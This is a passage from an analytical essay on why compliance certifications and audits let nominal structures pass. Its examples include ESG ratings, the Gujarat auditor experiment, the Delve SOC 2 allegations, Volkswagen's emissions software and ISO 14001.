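The sellers' environmental scores rose by 27% of a standard deviation, and they became 12 percentage points more likely to mention environmental improvements when presenting their results to investors. The EPA also took action against them less often. Duchin and colleagues found none of these effects among 41,001 sales of assets that did not release toxic chemicals, so selling part of a business does not by itself explain them.

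Suppose a company emits 150 units of carbon a year, sells a plant that emits 100 of them, and keeps buying everything the plant makes. The company's own emissions fall by two thirds, to 50, but the plant still emits 100 under its new owner, so the total is still 150.

Whether a rater notices depends on which emissions it counts. Carbon accounting divides a company's emissions into three groups. Scope 1 covers sources that the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain, from its suppliers to its customers. The sold plant moves from Scope 1 to the part of Scope 3 that covers purchased goods. (If it were a power station that sold its electricity back to the company, it would move to Scope 2.) A rater that adds Scope 3 to Scope 1 will see no improvement as long as the company buys all the output:

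| | Before the sale | Buys all the output | Buys 40% | Buys none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Scope 3 from the sold plant | 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Company's total | 150 | 150 | 90 | 50 |
| Actual emissions of all the plants | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Duchin and colleagues recommend that raters and regulators count pollution along the supply chain in this way. The last two columns show the limits of this remedy. If the plant finds other customers, the company's total falls even under Scope 3, though the air is no cleaner. To address this, a rater could also remove the plant from the company's past figures. The company's Scope 1 emissions would then be 50 both before and after the sale, and it would get no credit for improving.

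Scope 3 figures are also hard to obtain. Only 20% of companies in one large North American database disclose their emissions voluntarily, according to Raghunandan and Rajgopal, and the data provider estimates emissions for many of the others. If the plant's new owner publishes nothing and the rater assumes an industry average of 60 units instead of the true 100, the seller's total would be 110, an apparent 27% reduction. The Toxic Release Inventory avoids this problem for hazardous chemicals because it covers individual plants, so a rater can follow a plant from one owner to the next.

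Of all the practices in ESG ratings, these sales come closest to fronting, but they do transfer control. The South African founder who put shares in his foreman's name continued to run the firm, whereas the buyer of a polluting plant runs it, so an auditor who asked only who makes the decisions there would find nothing wrong. The seller may still benefit from a steady supply of the plant's products. To test for substance, an auditor would have to check whether the seller still depends on the plant and whether anyone has reduced its pollution.

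The seller's better rating may be correct if the rater is measuring financial risk, since the company no longer owns a plant that could bring it fines and clean-up costs. The complaint that raters have been fooled applies to ratings that claim to measure impact, and investors are also fooled if they read risk ratings as measures of impact.

The study measured toxic chemicals, so it does not show what happens to carbon emissions when companies sell oil fields or coal mines. Its data on business ties show which companies trade with each other, but not whether a seller kept buying the products of the plant it had sold. The researchers also point out that if many companies refuse to own polluting plants, the price of such plants may fall until fewer people build them. They found no sign of this by 2020, but it could take longer to appear.

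### When investors' pressure changes conduct

Pegoraro, Rizzo and Zambrana (2024), in *Perceived Corporate Values*, found that flows of money into and out of ESG funds respond strongly to legal trouble at the companies they hold. They measured each company's reputation for responsibility by studying which companies ESG investors favoured for reasons other than profit. When a company's reputation improved, its later legal risk and its returns were both lower. ESG investors therefore gave up some profit in exchange for holding companies with fewer violations and lawsuits.

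This seems to conflict with Raghunandan and Rajgopal's finding that ESG funds hold more companies that break labour law, but the two studies measure different things. Raghunandan and Rajgopal compare everything the funds own, while the later study tries to isolate the choices that investors make on ethical grounds. Investors may be better at spotting responsible companies than the funds' overall holdings suggest. The later study does not prove that investors caused companies to behave better, since they may have recognised companies that were already improving. But if a company loses shareholders because of a violation, its managers have another reason to prevent the next one.

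Even unverified claims can carry some information. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) models a company that wants a high share price and can call itself sustainable at no cost, in a market where only some investors care. Companies in the model do not always make false claims, so investors have some reason to believe what they hear. The paper also presents evidence for this mechanism from real companies.

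Public pledges have a worse record. Columbia Business School describes a study of American corporations that signed a pledge by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, to serve workers and communities as well as shareholders. The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than similar companies that had not signed, and did not improve after signing.

Pressure can also lead companies to improve only while someone is watching. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) studies how Chinese factories suppress pollution around investors' visits. It combines satellite readings of air pollution over the factories with the dates of the visits, which companies on the Shenzhen stock exchange must disclose. An investor who arrives on an agreed date may see a plant that is cleaner than usual. The satellite data work like a backcheck because they also cover the days when no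 visitor is expected.

### What the European Union now requires of raters

Since 2 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has required agencies that sell ESG ratings in the EU to be authorised and supervised by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, agencies already in business had until 2 August to say that they wanted to continue, and medium and large ones had until 2 November to apply for authorisation. Small agencies can use a lighter regime for three years.

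An agency that has notified ESMA goes onto the public register temporarily and can keep operating until ESMA decides on its application. For now, an agency's name on the register may mean only that it has told ESMA it intends to apply.

The regulation mainly requires raters to disclose information about themselves and their methods. The required disclosures, which Lexaris reproduces, include a rater's methods and any changes to them, its data sources, how it estimates missing figures, who owns it, and whether its methods are based on scientific evidence. A rater must also state whether a rating assesses risks, impacts or both. This should make it harder for a fund to present a risk rating as proof of good conduct, if its customers read the disclosures.

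Raters must also keep their rating work separate from other business that could create a conflict of interest, according to the European Parliament's summary. Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources* says that detailed rules on separation and disclosure came out on 28 July but apply retroactively from 2 July. Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026) reports that Britain's financial regulator published final rules in November, and that raters there will need authorisation only from 29 June 2028.

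The EU does not tell raters which topics to cover or how to measure them, so most of the disagreement that Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found could continue under the new rules. The regulation also exempts the publication of ESG data, according to the text on EU Monitor. Raters must now disclose changes to their methods, but a company that only sells emissions figures appears free to revise them without following these rules.

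The regulation also does not require raters to count Scope 3 emissions. A rater can still credit the company in the example for cutting its emissions from 150 to 50, as long as the rater discloses that its method covers only the plants a company owns.

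## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

In most auditing and certification, the firm under examination chooses and pays its own verifier. ESG ratings are an exception, since investors pay for most of them. A verifier chosen by its client can expect more work if it passes everybody, because failing a client puts next year's fee at risk and other firms may hear that the verifier is strict.

The arrangement also pushes down prices. A firm that only wants a pass will take the cheapest auditor who provides one, so auditors who check carefully lose business to those who don't. Even an auditor who would not falsify a result may drop the tests that could reveal a bad one.

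Reputation should limit the damage only when buyers can tell that an auditor is lenient and value its certificates less, and often they can't. The hospital's purchasing officer, for example, sees only an A. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues have also worried that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial even if they try. If so, changing how auditors earn their money might achieve little.

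*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two comparisons from credit rating, where borrowers often pay for their own ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of bundled loans and found that its internal monitoring team judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, and the two agencies may use different methods, but a difference in method would not obviously grow with the amount of business at stake.

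Having investors pay creates other temptations, which may have played a part in Refinitiv's rewritten scores.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

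The rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports and void that auditor's reports on other plants.

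Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The regulator agreed to test different rules on the 473 plants in two regions that needed this kind of audit. The researchers chose 233 at random for the reform and left the other 240 under the old rules as a control group. The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010, and the reform had four parts:

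- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks.

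The colleges were licensed to audit only a more polluting class of plants, so they did not compete with the auditors they were checking.

For the accuracy bonus, the researchers took each pollutant and calculated

**Δ = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / s**

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the backcheck readings vary. If an auditor reports 100, the backcheck finds 150 and s is 50, Δ is −1. The researchers averaged Δ over six water pollutants and over three air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. A scheme that copies this formula should ignore the minus signs before averaging. Otherwise an auditor can understate one pollutant, overstate another and still get a perfect score.

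A scheme can deter auditors with far fewer backchecks than it would need to deter each firm directly, because an auditor has many clients. If a team audits 15 plants and each has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance of at least one backcheck is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. An auditor who cheats for every client will therefore almost certainly be found out, provided the backcheckers are honest, even though any one cheating plant has a good chance of escaping.

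### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered backchecks at control plants, without warning the auditors. The clearest results are for suspended particulate matter, meaning fine dust and droplets, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre:

| Reading at control plants | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
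| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Further below | 20% | 22% |

The auditors' readings bunch just under the limit, but the backchecks do not. The bunching could be innocent if plants cleaned up only as much as the law demands, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the backchecks would have bunched there too.

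A dishonest auditor has reason to report a figure just under the limit, because it passes without attracting attention. Writing down a standard number also takes less work than documenting a very low one, so auditors probably reported some clean plants as dirtier than they were.

Across all pollutants, 56% of backcheck readings met the limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. Auditors therefore falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

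Any certification body can look for bunching in its own files, for example by counting how many applicants score 80 or 81 when the better grade starts at 80. A cluster there is a reason to investigate, but the body needs a second measurement to tell whether applicants worked to reach the threshold or their auditors gave them the points they lacked.

### The same auditors under two sets of rules

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. But at reform plants, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

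Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at reform plants than at control plants. This suggests that the reform did not simply attract honest auditors, although auditors did volunteer for it. If the firms had become more honest because researchers were watching, or because they were earning more, their reports should have changed at both kinds of plant. The result also counts against the idea that auditors cannot help being biased, at least where the job is to read an instrument.

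The same firms' pollution readings were 0.13 standard deviations higher at reform plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that difference equals 89% of the legal limit. A direct comparison with backchecks gives weaker evidence. Auditors' readings moved 0.21 standard deviations closer to the backchecks under the reform, but among firms that worked under both sets of rules the estimate falls to 0.15 and is no longer statistically significant. That comparison uses only about a twelfth as many readings.

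### Cleaner plants

The researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reform plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and often remained above the limits. Honest auditing changed conduct where a penalty was likely, and these plants faced the greatest risk of one. When its own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

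The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings. Capping these reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers think the readings are genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

Increasing inspections without changing the auditors' incentives did less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to a funder, describes a parallel trial in which retired staff of the regulator raised inspections at some plants from about two a year to four. The regulator then cited these plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly.

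### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every reform plant received the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would fail on their own. Auditors who earn more but face no backchecks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when backchecks are possible. If the researchers had assigned auditors but let plants set the fee, the fee might not have covered the cost of the measurements.

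There is some evidence for individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at reform plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus may well have caused this, but the number of audit firms in the reform also grew from 18 to 27 at that time, and the researchers had shown auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, which may itself have made them more careful. There are also tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after a recent backcheck, which would suggest that backchecks can help even where plants choose and pay the auditor.

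Higher pay alone probably mattered least. The reform raised the average fee by 21,000 rupees, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000, so for many auditors the raise did not cover the added cost of an honest audit.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, though they call these numbers "far from definitive". They also warn that backcheckers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

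India has since adopted one part of the design nationally. The environment ministry issued audit rules in August 2025 that provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could damage the auditors' credibility. Duflo and colleagues recommended random assignment together with backchecks and fixed payments. If their reasoning is right, random assignment will achieve much less without the other two.

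### The Delve affair

In technology compliance, a compliance software vendor often acts as an intermediary between the audited firm and its auditor. A company that sells software to large businesses usually needs a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls. Compliance vendors sell tools that collect evidence for the audit, and many also refer customers to auditors.

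Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, is one of these vendors. It promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days, raised $32 million in July 2025 and reached a valuation of $300 million.

In March 2026 an anonymous author, deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of faking compliance. The author claimed to work for a Delve client and to have investigated with users at other clients, after an email in December told hundreds of customers that a public spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports. The main allegations are:

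- Delve wrote the auditors' test procedures and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence, and audit firms signed the results.
- Its software offered customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.
- Customers could publish a web page listing their security measures before they had done any work, and some of the measures never existed.

Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* also notes a claim that 321 of 322 public security pages listed identical SOC 2 controls. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many small software companies need the same controls, and a shared template would produce the same list whether or not each company had put them in place. Identical audit conclusions would be harder to explain, since an auditor is supposed to reach them separately for each client.

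The author also describes how the price of a SOC 2 package fell during negotiations from $15,000 to $6,000, including a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt by specialists to break into the system). Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, that would be only $30 an hour. If the account is accurate, the offer resembles the audits in Gujarat that were sold for less than the measurements cost. But a well-funded start-up may also sell at a loss to win customers.

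Delve disputes the accusations. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to." He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting any automation involved in the auditors' work. He also wrote that someone had bought the product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots. He called policy templates standard in the industry and said Delve's were only starting points. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve has given the same explanation for why the reports were similar.

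Even if someone stole the data, that would not settle whether the reports were genuine. Kaushik's examples of unfair criticism concern Delve's automation, its use of open-source code and its templates, but not the most serious charge, that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions. His promise to halt automation that touched the audits suggests that such automation existed, but not that it wrote the auditors' opinions.

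No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, says it is "looking into" anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It says it will act against members if it finds they broke professional standards, and will refer unlicensed firms to state authorities.

Inc. reports that several well-known Delve clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced moves to competitors without waiting for a ruling. They had reason to hurry. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that a company that relied on a flawed certificate may be liable.

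### When a vendor brings the clients

In February 2026, before the exposé, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of "fast and easy" threaten SOC credibility* (2026) warned auditors about vendors that impose unrealistic deadlines or promise customers a favourable result. In April, the journal's *SOC engagements* (2026) listed contract terms that can compromise an auditor's independence, such as those that let a vendor set the audit fee, sit in on the auditor's meetings with the client, or charge the auditor for access to evidence.

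Referrals may create a stronger conflict of interest than an ordinary client does. Suppose an auditor has 100 clients, 80 of whom came through one vendor. If the auditor fails a client that came independently, it risks losing that one client, but if it fails one of the vendor's customers, it could lose all 80. A rule that covers only the relationship between auditor and client would not address this conflict.

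The profession's main safeguard is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. The AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) says that firms in its programme must have a review every three years. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If timelines look unreasonable or other warning signs appear, reviewers may take about five files from different partners and compare them with each other and with earlier reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the auditor did not examine each client's own risks, and the reviewer should then treat the work as failing professional standards.

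Detecting copying this way takes little effort, but it is not a backcheck, because the reviewer compares documents and does not return to the client to retest its security. An audit firm could pass by varying the wording and sample sizes, much as the invented HUBZone firms passed with forged papers.

### Ways to appoint and pay an auditor

The options differ in whose favour an auditor needs to win:

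| Arrangement | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The firm chooses and pays | The auditor can specialise and get to know the firm | Leniency and low prices win business |
| The firm chooses and pays, but must change auditors regularly | Long friendships end, and a successor may expose old mistakes | Each new auditor still wants to be hired |
| Buyers or investors pay | The audited firm loses its leverage | Many users prefer to let others pay, and some want a particular result |
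| The scheme assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee | The auditor gains nothing by pleasing the firm | Someone must set the right fee and run the assignment honestly |
| Government inspectors do the work | They don't depend on fees | They may be too few, or open to bribes |

Three former heads of America's financial regulator recommended forced rotation to Congress before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which reformed corporate auditing without adopting it. Gujarat's experience is discouraging, because its old system already had a three-year limit and still produced false reports. A milder reform is payment in advance, which New York's attorney general negotiated with credit rating agencies in 2008. An agency that already has its fee has less to lose by giving an unwelcome rating, though it may still want the next job.

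Having buyers pay for audits works only if they want accurate results. Investors who hold a bond generally do, because a default would cost them money. A prime contractor that needs to meet a DBE goal may be content with any certified firm, and would have little reason to pay an auditor who might disqualify that firm.

Assigning auditors to clients for a fixed fee has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from a setting that suited the approach. Auditors in Gujarat took a standard set of measurements in a day, and another team could repeat them within two weeks. An auditor who has to learn how a large organisation works needs longer, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning such auditors for more than a year at a time. A single fee would also underpay auditors with complicated clients and tempt them to rush, so a scheme would need several fee bands.

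Paying auditors for accuracy is harder when they report a judgement than when they report an instrument reading, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a physician could really have stopped a release. A bonus for agreement might teach auditors to guess what the backchecker will write. It would be safer to reward them for correctly reporting facts that a second visitor can confirm, such as whether the company withheld a release that the physician had rejected.

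A scheme can fund assigned auditors by charging every applicant in a fee band the same levy. If a backcheck costs as much as an audit, checking one audit in five adds 20% to the cost of auditing. At Gujarat's rates, a levy of 54,000 rupees per plant would cover audits and backchecks, more than twice what plants had been paying. Such an increase would burden small firms most, and a scheme that wants to keep them in may have to subsidise their levy.

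Assigning auditors also gives power to whoever does it. The officials who manipulated the scores for PRASA's locomotive tender could just as easily have sent a friendly auditor to a favoured bidder. A public draw would make that harder, especially if someone outside the scheme conducted it and published the list of eligible auditors beforehand.

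## Design features that let nominal structures pass

South Africa's scorecard, American procurement preferences and ESG ratings reward different things, but nominal structures pass them for much the same reasons. Eight design features account for most cases. A regime usually has several at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

| Feature | How it helps a nominal structure | Where it appeared | Evidence |
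|---|---|---|---|
| The score records legal form | A share transfer or job title earns points without moving any decisions | South African ownership points | Rule texts and individual cases |
| The applicant writes the evidence, or hires whoever does | The verifier compares papers only with other papers | South African affidavits, forged HUBZone applications, plant audits in Gujarat | Randomised experiment and covert tests |
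| A large benefit starts at one threshold | The last few points are worth far more than the others | The 51% rule for small South African firms, pollution limits in Gujarat | Bunched readings in Gujarat, otherwise inference |
| Disclosure earns points | Publishing a policy or a figure raises the score, whatever the firm does | ESG ratings | Statistical studies without an experiment |
| The applicant draws the boundary | The firm moves harm or work outside the unit that the verifier examines | Sales of polluting plants, Swifambo's agreement with Vossloh | Large comparison for plant sales, a court case for Swifambo |
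| The test is predictable | The firm behaves well only during the test | Volkswagen's diesel cars, Chinese factories before investors' visits | Individual cases and satellite data |
| Points elsewhere offset a lack of control | A firm can skip the items on control and still pass | South Africa's generic scorecard | Arithmetic, with no data on how often firms do it |
| Detection and penalties are weak | Faking costs less than complying, even after the risk of a penalty | South African fronting cases | Partial support from the Gujarat experiment |

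A firm gains by faking compliance if the saving exceeds the expected loss, or r − f > p(B + F). Most of these features affect this inequality. Scoring legal form keeps f, the cost of faking, low. Relying on applicants' own evidence and predictable tests lowers p, the chance of detection. But disclosure points and boundaries that firms draw themselves don't fit the inequality well, because a firm that uses them may not be breaking any rule. More frequent checks won't catch such a firm, so the scheme would have to change its criteria.

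A threshold concentrates much of the benefit in the few points near the cutoff. Suppose a certificate is worth 30 to a software vendor and requires 80 points out of 100. A vendor with 78 points gains the full 30 by inventing two more. If the benefit instead rose by 0.3 with each point, two invented points would bring only 0.6. A gradual scale would not stop large-scale faking, though, because inventing 80 points would still bring 24.

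Before anyone applies, a scorecard's designer can check whether points elsewhere can offset a zero for control. They can if the maximum score minus the points available for control is at least the pass mark. South Africa's generic scorecard has a maximum of 118 points including bonuses, of which 19 are for management control. A firm with full marks elsewhere therefore scores 99 without any control points, which is enough for Level 2 and one point short of Level 1.

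### Volkswagen's emissions software

Carmakers in the United States must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their vehicles meet federal emission standards. Every vehicle sold also needs a certificate of conformity from the agency, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The laboratory emissions test follows a set procedure so regulators can compare cars, but this means carmakers also know what to expect.

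Volkswagen installed software that recognised emissions tests. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice of violation, which says the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. If these matched the test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reports that about 482,000 cars in the United States were involved, from model years 2009 to 2015.

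This was illegal, and Volkswagen admitted it, so the case goes well beyond nominal compliance. It is still useful to designers because the indicator was so good. The test measured actual exhaust emissions, whereas most of the scorecards described so far count documents. The laboratory readings were also accurate, so a more precise instrument would not have exposed the software.

DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after an independent analysis. Researchers at West Virginia University had measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Their work served as a backcheck under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the EPA responded by adding evaluations to its own testing to look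 for such devices.

An EPA laboratory using the same procedure would have got the same misleading result, so the failure can't be blamed on carmakers certifying their own cars. The case is therefore good evidence that predictability alone can defeat a test, though it doesn't show how often this happens. Few firms could write such software, but a firm that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it without special technical skill.

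An auditor is more likely to find problems if the vendor doesn't know in advance which sites she will visit. Suppose a vendor has installed its software in 50 hospitals and clinicians can't overrule it in 25 of them. If the auditor announces which five hospitals she will visit, the vendor can fix those five and pass. If she picks five at random on the day, the chance that clinicians can overrule the software in all five is (25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46), or about 2.5%. She therefore has about a 97.5% chance of visiting at least one hospital with the problem, although she still has to recognise it when she gets there.

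### Firms with an ISO 14001 certificate

Certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, rewards a facility for its management system rather than its environmental results. According to Nemati (2019), the standard helps a facility set environmental policies, goals and plans and monitor its progress, and the facility chooses the body that audits it. The standard does not limit how much a facility may pollute.

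Ferron Vilchez (2016) assumes that managers can adopt the standard symbolically, rather than simply accept or reject it. In a 2011 study, Petra Christmann and Deepa Aravind tested whether symbolic adoption matters for pollution. They compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities, then divided the certified ones by how well they had implemented the standard. The low implementers had spent little time or money on maintaining and updating their systems.

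Overall, certified facilities showed no statistically significant difference in performance from uncertified ones. Among them, high implementers performed better than uncertified facilities, while low implementers showed no statistically significant difference. A buyer who saw only the certificate could not have told high implementers from low implementers.

An average can hide such a difference. If 30% of certified facilities applied the standard and cut their pollution by 10%, while the rest changed nothing, the average cut would be only 3%, which a study could miss. However, Aravind and Christmann's comparison doesn't prove that the standard caused the better results. Well-run facilities may maintain their management systems and also pollute less for other reasons.

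Other studies disagree about the average effect. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* covered 12 years and compared 66 Swedish manufacturers that had ISO 14001 systems with 50 that did not. After accounting for improvements that firms had made before adopting the standard, it found little statistical evidence that certified firms did better. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016), in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied American makers of transport equipment and found a significant reduction in toxic releases at the top 10% of release levels. These results are compatible if the heaviest polluters have the most to cut, as the dirtiest plants in Gujarat did. In that case, ISO 14001 has some effect, but the certificate is a poor guide to what any one facility has done.

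### How far the experiment reaches

Only the Gujarat study tested a rule change by random assignment. It supports the table's rows on applicants' evidence and weak detection, but cannot separate their effects because the reform changed both at once.

GAO's covert HUBZone applications were also a direct test, and they showed that forged papers could pass. But GAO did not randomly assign applications to different procedures, so the comparison between its two rounds is weaker than the one in Gujarat. Although the studies of ESG disclosure and plant sales have much larger samples, companies chose what to publish or sell, and those that sell polluting plants may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

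The evidence on legal form is that some rules can be satisfied by a front, and regulators say some firms have satisfied them that way. The arguments about thresholds and offsetting rely mainly on calculations of what a firm could gain, which don't show how many firms act on that incentive.

### Is design really the cause?

Enforcement may matter more than design. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply according to their customers' preferences, monitoring and expected sanctions, and to their own capabilities. Certification alone therefore can't explain why some of these firms complied more than others. South Africa's few criminal referrals also suggest that many fronts face little risk of punishment.

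Enforcement matters, but penalties can't make up for a test that almost never detects anything. In the first section's example, a vendor saves 8 by faking compliance and would lose contracts worth 30 if caught. If the chance of detection is 1%, the fine would have to be at least 770 to deter it, because the vendor's total loss if caught would then be 800, and 1% of 800 is 8. Few vendors could pay a fine more than 25 times the value of their contracts, and a legal cap like South Africa's would rule it out. Hiring more inspectors wouldn't help either if they only read affidavits, because the test's design limits what they can find.

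Corruption explains some cases better than design does, especially the locomotive contract, where PRASA's officials manipulated the scores. But GAO's invented firms got their certificates without help from inside the certifying agency. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants where the rules had changed, so at least some dishonesty depends on design.

More troublingly, the design may itself be a result of influence. *Drifting Ideals* (2026) notes that powerful actors can capture sustainability labels, and an industry that wants weak tests may help to write them. The Department of Transportation refused when American prime contractors wanted a looser rule on materials, but another agency might have agreed. If this explanation is right, better design features won't achieve much unless the scheme also limits who can change them.

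Cheating may also just be easier to see where somebody keeps records. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied how facilities responded when the EPA expanded the list of chemicals in its Toxic Release Inventory. Such an expansion can raise total reported releases even if no plant pollutes more. Likewise, South Africa has a public body that counts fronting complaints, and a country without one might have just as many fronts but no figures on them.

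This objection means that regimes can't be ranked by their number of scandals. It also weakens the table, since most of the cases became known because something went wrong, and schemes with the same features may have worked well without attracting investigators. The objection applies much less to the Gujarat results, because the researchers took backchecks at both groups of plants and could compare the groups directly.

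### When a structure on paper becomes real

Some sociologists would say that the table's picture of organisations is too static. A policy that starts out for show still gives employees and outsiders a commitment they can hold the organisation to, and a scheme that rejects every symbolic structure may destroy some that would have become real.

In a 2010 article, Tim Hallett described an American elementary school that had treated accountability largely as a formality until a new principal began to supervise teachers closely in its name. The policy became part of daily work, but teachers no longer knew what to expect and fought the change. Hallett's approach is known as inhabited institutionalism. Carrigan explains in *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020) that outside pressures shape how people in an organisation deal with each other without fully determining it, so the same policy can mean different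 things in different places.

Also in 2010, András Tilcsik described a slower change at a government agency in a post-communist country. Its leaders disliked a formal policy and kept it separate from their real decisions. To appear to follow it, they hired people with the right training, who turned out to believe in the policy. As these recruits gained influence, the agency began to follow the policy in practice.

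In 2013, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen made a related argument about what they called "aspirational talk" in corporate responsibility. A company that announces an ideal it has not reached may move closer to that ideal, because employees and critics can quote the announcement back to it. Their later article, *License to Critique*, acknowledges growing dissatisfaction with sustainability standards that fail to deliver the expected improvements.

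The school and the agency show that such change is possible, but not that it is common, since researchers write about organisations where something interesting happened. Many symbolic ISO 14001 systems could have become real over 12 years, yet the Swedish study found little average benefit. Companies that signed the Business Roundtable's pledge did not improve afterwards. Outsiders may also lower their standards, as American judges did when they began to accept grievance procedures as signs of compliance.

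In both organisations that changed, somebody wanted the policy to work and had, or later gained, enough power to apply it. The policy was also explicit, so its supporters could point to it. *The case for an inhabited institutionalism in organizational research* (2021) asks how change is possible when institutions shape the interests of the people who would have to make it. In Tilcsik's agency, new people with different convictions made change possible.

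A front usually lacks these conditions. The electrician's foreman depends on the founder for his job, and a private agreement overrides his rights as a registered shareholder. Nobody is likely to hire a second foreman who believes in the first one's authority. Waiting gives the founder more time to profit, while competitors who transferred real control lose contracts.

The hospital vendor's physician could be in either position. If she works alone for two days a month and the head of engineering can overrule her, her role is unlikely to become more effective over time. If she works full-time and has a written veto that the engineers have so far ignored, a serious error or a new manager could lead her to use it. Her veto would be more useful if hospitals knew about it and could ask why she had not stopped a dangerous release.

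In a scheme's early years, when few vendors have working oversight, there is a reasonable case for giving the second vendor time. But the full benefit would reward it for making no further progress, so it makes more sense to offer a smaller benefit and set a date by which the physician must have real authority. Under the first vendor's documents, someone else already has the final say, and the scheme has no reason to wait for that to change on its own.

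## What existing AI audits and certificates check

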